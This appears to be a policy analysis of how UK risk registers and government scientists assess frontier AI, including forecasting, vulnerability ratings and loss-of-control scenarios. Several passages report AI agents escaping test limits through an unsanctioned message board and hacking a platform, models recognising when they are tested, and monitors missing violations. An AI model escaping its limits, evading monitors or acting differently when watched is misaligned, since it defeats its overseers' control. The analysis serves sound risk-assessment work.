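The analysis concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its evidence includes the claim that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, a figure from a 2023 review. The harms it describes include:

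- biased decisions, and data that attackers have deliberately corrupted
- convincing disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material
- easier cyber attacks
- disruption to jobs, which could also reduce income tax revenue
- wider global inequality and higher energy use

In the near future, officials say, disinformation could deepen mistrust and open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers. Over the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race. They also say AI could add to two kinds of acute risk by helping people design biological weapons and carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. Most of these statements use "could" or "may". The entry uses "likely" only once, for a benefit, huge gains in productivity. It doesn't mention loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight.

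The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. It lists 95 risks, up from 89, after officials added seven and removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office (2026) announced that the new risks included cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked them to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The accompanying guide still classes AI as a chronic risk. In it, the government says it is monitoring how AI affects the register's other risks, for example by automating cyber attacks and making them easier to launch. The guide doesn't mention loss of control among the most significant risks or in its passage on AI.

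### What AI lacks as a chronic risk

An acute risk has a likelihood score, a worst-case scenario for planners, and a lead department responsible for the assessment. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* has none of these, though it names bodies that work on AI safety, such as AISI. Officials suggest that organisations write their own scenarios by combining several chronic risks. In their worked example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, firms try to hire more cyber defenders, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many of the firms exposed.

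The government also reviews chronic risks, including AI, on a slower timetable than acute ones. Officials can now update their assessment of an acute risk whenever the evidence changes, but the government has promised the next *Chronic Risks Analysis* only by the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The current edition came out nine months before AISI first reported that a model had taken over a whole simulated network.

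AI can still affect the scores of acute risks. At every update, the departments that own those risks must provide evidence of how chronic risks make them worse. This works well when criminals or hostile states use AI as a tool, because officials can raise the likelihood of the relevant attack. Loss of control is harder to account for this way, since the AI system itself would cause the emergency and there might be no existing risk to adjust.

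The register's definitions allow for an AI scenario. Terrorism, cyber threats and animal disease are on the list of chronic risks, yet the register also includes specific terrorist attacks, cyber attacks and outbreaks. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and disabled a payment network would be a discrete event that needed an emergency response. Officials would have to decide whether to classify it as malicious, which would determine whether they estimated its likelihood over two years or five, but the register could include it either way.

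A better argument for leaving it out is that the register is meant to cover a representative set of risks, not every possible cause of a disaster. Officials choose that set and prepare for the consequences that many of the risks share. A hospital without power needs the same generators whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI agent cut the supply.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question asking whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, did not say whether it would in his written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and already covers AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control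 scenarios, but he gave no details of them that an outside emergency planner could use.

The government itself later weakened the argument from shared consequences. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office (2026) announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that officials were working with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warned that a major incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that the response would need new expertise. If so, generators and general emergency plans will not be enough, and planners need a scenario that accounts for how fast such an incident could spread.

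The government also promised to explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime should protect essential services against loss of control, and to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Near-miss reports could be especially useful for the register because they would give officials some data on an event that has rarely or never happened in full. For example, if AI agents escaped their limits fifty times a year and operators stopped them every time, officials could at least examine what would have to go wrong for operators to fail.

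### Assessing vulnerability alongside likelihood

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, has argued that the government should assess vulnerability as well as likelihood. Vulnerability here means how badly an event would damage the country, given its defences and ability to recover. This approach is attractive for AI because there is no record of past loss-of-control disasters from which to calculate a frequency, but organisations can still test their vulnerability. For example, a bank can find out how long it could operate without its main software supplier, and a water company can test whether its staff could run the pumps by hand.

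Officials who know the vulnerability can also make some decisions without agreeing on a probability. Suppose an AI incident would cost £20 billion, and a £100 million backup system would halve the damage. The system would save £10 billion if the incident happened, so it is worth buying if the chance of the incident during the system's lifetime is above 1%. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 2% or 20% can still agree to buy it, but if they disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 5%, they need to look at the likelihood again.

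Likelihood is even harder to leave out when risks compete for the same money. Britain is far more vulnerable to a large asteroid than to a flooded river, but it makes sense to spend more on floods because they are so much more common. A ranking by vulnerability alone would put the asteroid first. Departments also already include the vulnerability of targets when they estimate the likelihood of malicious acts, so adding vulnerability to the ranking could count the same weakness twice. A separate vulnerability rating would let readers see a factor that is now buried in a single percentage, but officials would have to keep the rating out of the ranking or remove vulnerability from the likelihood estimate.

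Having probabilities doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts on both likelihood and vulnerability. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. The survey's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. On the register's scale, harm of that size to the UK would score 5 for impact, and all 18 risks would score 4 or 5 for likelihood, so the matrix would barely distinguish between them. The estimates also look high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. The risks surely overlap, but anyone planning with these estimates would first want to know how much.

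The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. These ratings would help a government decide where to test its defences first, but not how much to spend on AI rather than on pandemics or floods.

British officials have recently done more work on vulnerability, mainly that of people. The UK government developed a Risk Vulnerability Tool with the Office for National Statistics to help public servants protect vulnerable people, and a new expert panel considers how emergencies could worsen inequalities. For AI, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists three example vulnerabilities without rating how serious they are: groups that biased systems could harm, workers in repetitive jobs, and targets of cyber attack.

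The register could include a vulnerability rating and still rank its risks, because it requires only a likelihood band for each risk and can show uncertainty about which band is right. If experts' estimates of the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario ranged from 0.1% to 4%, its uncertainty line would cross the three lowest bands. Even with this very wide range, the scenario would rank below the pandemic for likelihood, and planners could use the vulnerability rating to decide which services to protect while experts still disagreed.

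## Whether government should put probabilities on transformative AI

An uncertainty line must rest on estimates, but the government's scientific advisers have been reluctant to estimate whether, and when, AI will become transformative, changing society on the scale of an industrial revolution. Official papers more often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. The Government Office for Science took up the question just before the Bletchley summit, in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023).

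More than 50 experts contributed. Their estimates for the arrival of an initial AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and the office warned that the experts were not a representative sample. It also cited surveys from 2011 to 2022, which gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

Those dates also imply probabilities for earlier years if the chance is assumed to be the same every year from 2023. An even chance by 2040 then means about 25% by 2030, and an even chance by 2068 means about 10%. This assumption is crude, but it turns the surveys into a range a planner could use, from "highly unlikely" to "unlikely" on the yardstick.

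The office made no such calculation because it regarded quantitative forecasting as "a limited tool". Forecasters have to make assumptions about the future, often come from a narrow pool of expertise, and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. They may overlook what people can do by combining several AI systems, or how regulation and public attitudes affect uptake. Surveys are hard to compare because they define human-level AI differently, and some have small samples or poor designs.

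Most of these objections apply equally to forecasts in words, and the office made several of those. It judged it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, given enough data, computing power, funding and skills, and "highly likely" that only a few companies would build them. It did not give its own probability for AGI.

The office had a better reason for preferring to ask about particular capabilities, such as planning, memory and self-improvement. A model could far surpass people at some tasks and lag behind at others, so it could be dangerous without counting as AGI. This is a good argument against forecasting AGI, but not against forecasting in general, since a narrow capability is much easier to turn into a question with a clear answer.

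### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science wrote five scenarios instead of a forecast. It chose five uncertainties that matter for AI's future and combined them using workshops and general morphological analysis, which looks for plausible combinations of several variables. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the fuller report on the exercise, scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty.

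| Uncertainty | Unpredictable advanced AI | AI disrupts the workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a knife edge | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No scenario is largely benign. The office left new government policies out of the scenarios so that departments could try out policies in each one, and most of the experts thought that AI without new policies would cause serious problems. The office also said it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios therefore all assume something the office did not expect to happen, and anyone who reads them as a forecast will be too pessimistic.

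The office gave none of the scenarios a probability, which is reasonable for whole scenarios. Five variables with five levels each have 3,125 combinations, and each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. A probability for one feature, such as a capability score of 4 or 5 by 2030, would be more useful. Three of the five scenarios have such a score, but that doesn't make its probability three in five.

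### The "knife edge" scenario and the events of 2026

In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company claims to have built AGI as 2030 approaches. Evaluators don't know whether to trust their tests, because the system may recognise when it is being tested and hide things. Some researchers fear that it could evade its safeguards, run its own training or improve its own code.

Several of these worries had become practical problems by December 2026. A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarises evidence that AISI sent to the Prime Minister in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of test runs that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. Anthropic reported that AI models led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test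 by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister about the incident in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

The scenario matches events less well on access. It puts open-source developers far behind the leading companies, but the AI Security Institute found that recent open models perform as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The scenario also places its most serious worries close to 2030, about three years later than they appeared.

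The office can't claim a successful forecast, since it presented the scenario only as plausible. For the same reason, nobody can count "AI disappoints" as a failed forecast, even though the models that took over AISI's test networks were already more capable than the systems it describes, which struggle with multi-step tasks. If the office had treated the five scenarios as broad types that covered every possibility and given each 20%, ruling one out would have raised the others to 25%. Without starting probabilities, a department can see that the world has changed but can't tell how far to shift its plans.

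### What "highly unlikely" means for an existential threat

The UK government paper's summary is where it comes closest to giving a probability for the worst outcome. The office found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, which it defined as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It added that many experts see this as "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the yardstick.

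The office printed the yardstick at the end of the paper and used several of its terms in the text, but never stated that the paper's wording follows the scale. In the main text, it described the same expert view as "very low likelihood", which is not a yardstick term and sounds closer to "remote chance" (up to 5%). The judgement also belongs to the experts, who may not have had the yardstick in mind. It therefore seems better to read the words in their ordinary sense.

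If the office did mean 10–20%, the sentence is alarming, because the experts it cites for reassurance would be putting the chance of extinction or collapse at one in ten or more. If that chance applied to a five-year period, the National Risk Register would rate the risk 4 out of 5 for likelihood, the same as its pandemic scenario, and 5 for impact. But the sentence has no time limit, and a 15% chance by 2100, spread evenly from 2023, is only about 1% in any five years.

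If the office meant the words in their ordinary sense, readers have no number, and those who look for one in the chart at the back will get one that is too high. An expert who thinks the chance is 1% and another who thinks it is one in a million could both call it very low.

Under either reading, the experts may also have been judging the chance of catastrophe after a failure, not the overall chance, because the sentence is about AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". If the chance of such a failure is 20%, and the chance of catastrophe after it is 15%, the overall chance is 3%. The office could have avoided these ambiguities by asking its experts for percentages, with a date and a definition, and publishing the spread of their answers, almost exactly as it had done for the arrival of AGI.

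### What numbers would add

Numerical probabilities make disagreements visible. Two officials can agree that an existential threat "cannot be ruled out" when one thinks the chance is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 30%, and they may not discover the difference until they have to divide a budget.

Mistakes are also easier to find when estimates are numerical. Anyone can combine the estimates in the 2026 survey on catastrophic AI harms and see that they look too high. If the same experts had written only that each catastrophe "could" happen, readers would not have noticed the problem.

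Giving a number also lets officials show how new evidence changes their estimate, which the word "could" would not show. Suppose an official gives a 10% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030, then sees a result that is four times as likely if that will happen as if it won't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so the new probability is about 31%.

### Objections to official probabilities

**Definitions.** Experts disagree about what would count as AGI, so they might never agree that a forecast about it had come true. Forecasters can avoid this by asking about something observable, but what they choose may be a poor measure of AGI. "Will a leading company announce that it has built AGI by 2030?" has a clear answer, but the answer depends partly on marketing. Several narrower questions would work better. The office listed four developments that could make the current approach to building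 AI falter: a shortage of computing power, a plateau in the gains from larger models, a shortage of good training data, and slow adoption. Each could become a question with a date and a threshold, though together they wouldn't cover everything ministers want to know.

A forecast for 2070 can't be scored in time to help anyone decide whether to trust the forecaster. Shorter-term questions provide earlier feedback, but someone who is good at predicting next year's models may be no good at predicting their effects on society decades later. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer, and it is a reason to give long-term forecasts wide ranges and low confidence ratings, and to rely on them less than on forecasts for the next two or three years.

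There is no record of past AI transformations from which to calculate a frequency. But officials who decline to give a probability must still decide how much to spend, and that decision implies a rough one. A more serious worry is that newspapers would repeat an official figure such as "3%" without its range or its low confidence rating, and that opponents of regulation could present it as a 97% chance that all will be well. Publishing the spread of expert estimates instead of a single figure would reduce this danger.

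The people who know most about the next AI models work for the companies that build them. The office judged it "highly likely" that the need to attract investment influences what industry figures say, in private as well as in public. Scoring their forecasts gives them some reason to be honest, but a poor score matters little compared with a successful funding round, so a tournament should also include forecasters with no stake in the companies.

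**Effects of policy.** A forecast of disaster may prompt the government to prevent it, and the forecast will then look wrong. Forecasters can instead estimate the chance of an outcome with a new law and without one, but they can score only the estimate for the course the government takes.

Tests are the best guide to what AI models can do now, but a law or a new safety regime can take years to prepare, so officials who wait for a test result may act too late. Ministers nonetheless sometimes prefer measurement to prediction. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the institute's testing for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of thinking about AI.

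### Attempts to forecast AI

PHIA began putting percentages on AI questions before the Government Office for Science published its doubts. In February 2023, INFER announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would post identical questions about AI, biofuels, the future of the internet and other subjects on their separate sites. Forecasters would give probabilities and reasons, and the organisers would look for agreement, disagreement and early warnings.

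The two crowds could draw on the same public news, so agreement between them would be fairly weak evidence. Disagreement would be more useful, because if officials said 20% and INFER's forecasters said 60%, their written reasons might show what one group had missed. Scores on the settled questions would be the most direct test of how well British officials forecast AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked for forecasts over both short and long horizons in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Both figures are a "remote chance" on the yardstick, although the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'.

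The tournament also asked whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups did badly, with Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. The result favours the experts on the pace of progress in mathematics, since they gave it nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did. It is much weaker evidence about which group is right on extinction, which also depends on how people respond to dangerous AI. The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts repeatedly to track how their forecasts change as models improve.

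AI forecasters could make this kind of work much cheaper. The best bots nearly matched professionals in a 2026 contest, which suggests that a department could use them to review hundreds of narrow questions daily. But the contest's questions were settled within months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

### The warning of November 2026

On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about the use of AI to build more capable AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that, if nothing changed, AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read out their central warning to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

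The warning has no probability or date. "Highly uncertain" resembles a low confidence rating, but it describes a claim about what "could" happen, and almost no outcome would contradict that claim.

There were plenty of figures on the present state of AI. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 8, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 28. On oversight, ai-monitor reports that people reviewed only about 50 of roughly 100,000 records flagged by an automated monitor at Anthropic. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could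 also read that model's written reasoning.

The warning grew firmer as others repeated it. Burnham told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript this is his own remark, but *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes it to the letter. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, was more cautious. It described the extent and speed of the automation as uncertain and said that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

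The directors may have had good reasons to leave out a probability. A single figure would probably have dominated the news, and Burnham did not need one to call for independent checks on AI companies. But they could have added a forecast about something they already measure, such as the chance that the best available monitor will still miss more than a fifth of known violations in a fixed set of tests at the end of 2027. AISI could then run the tests and publish the score.
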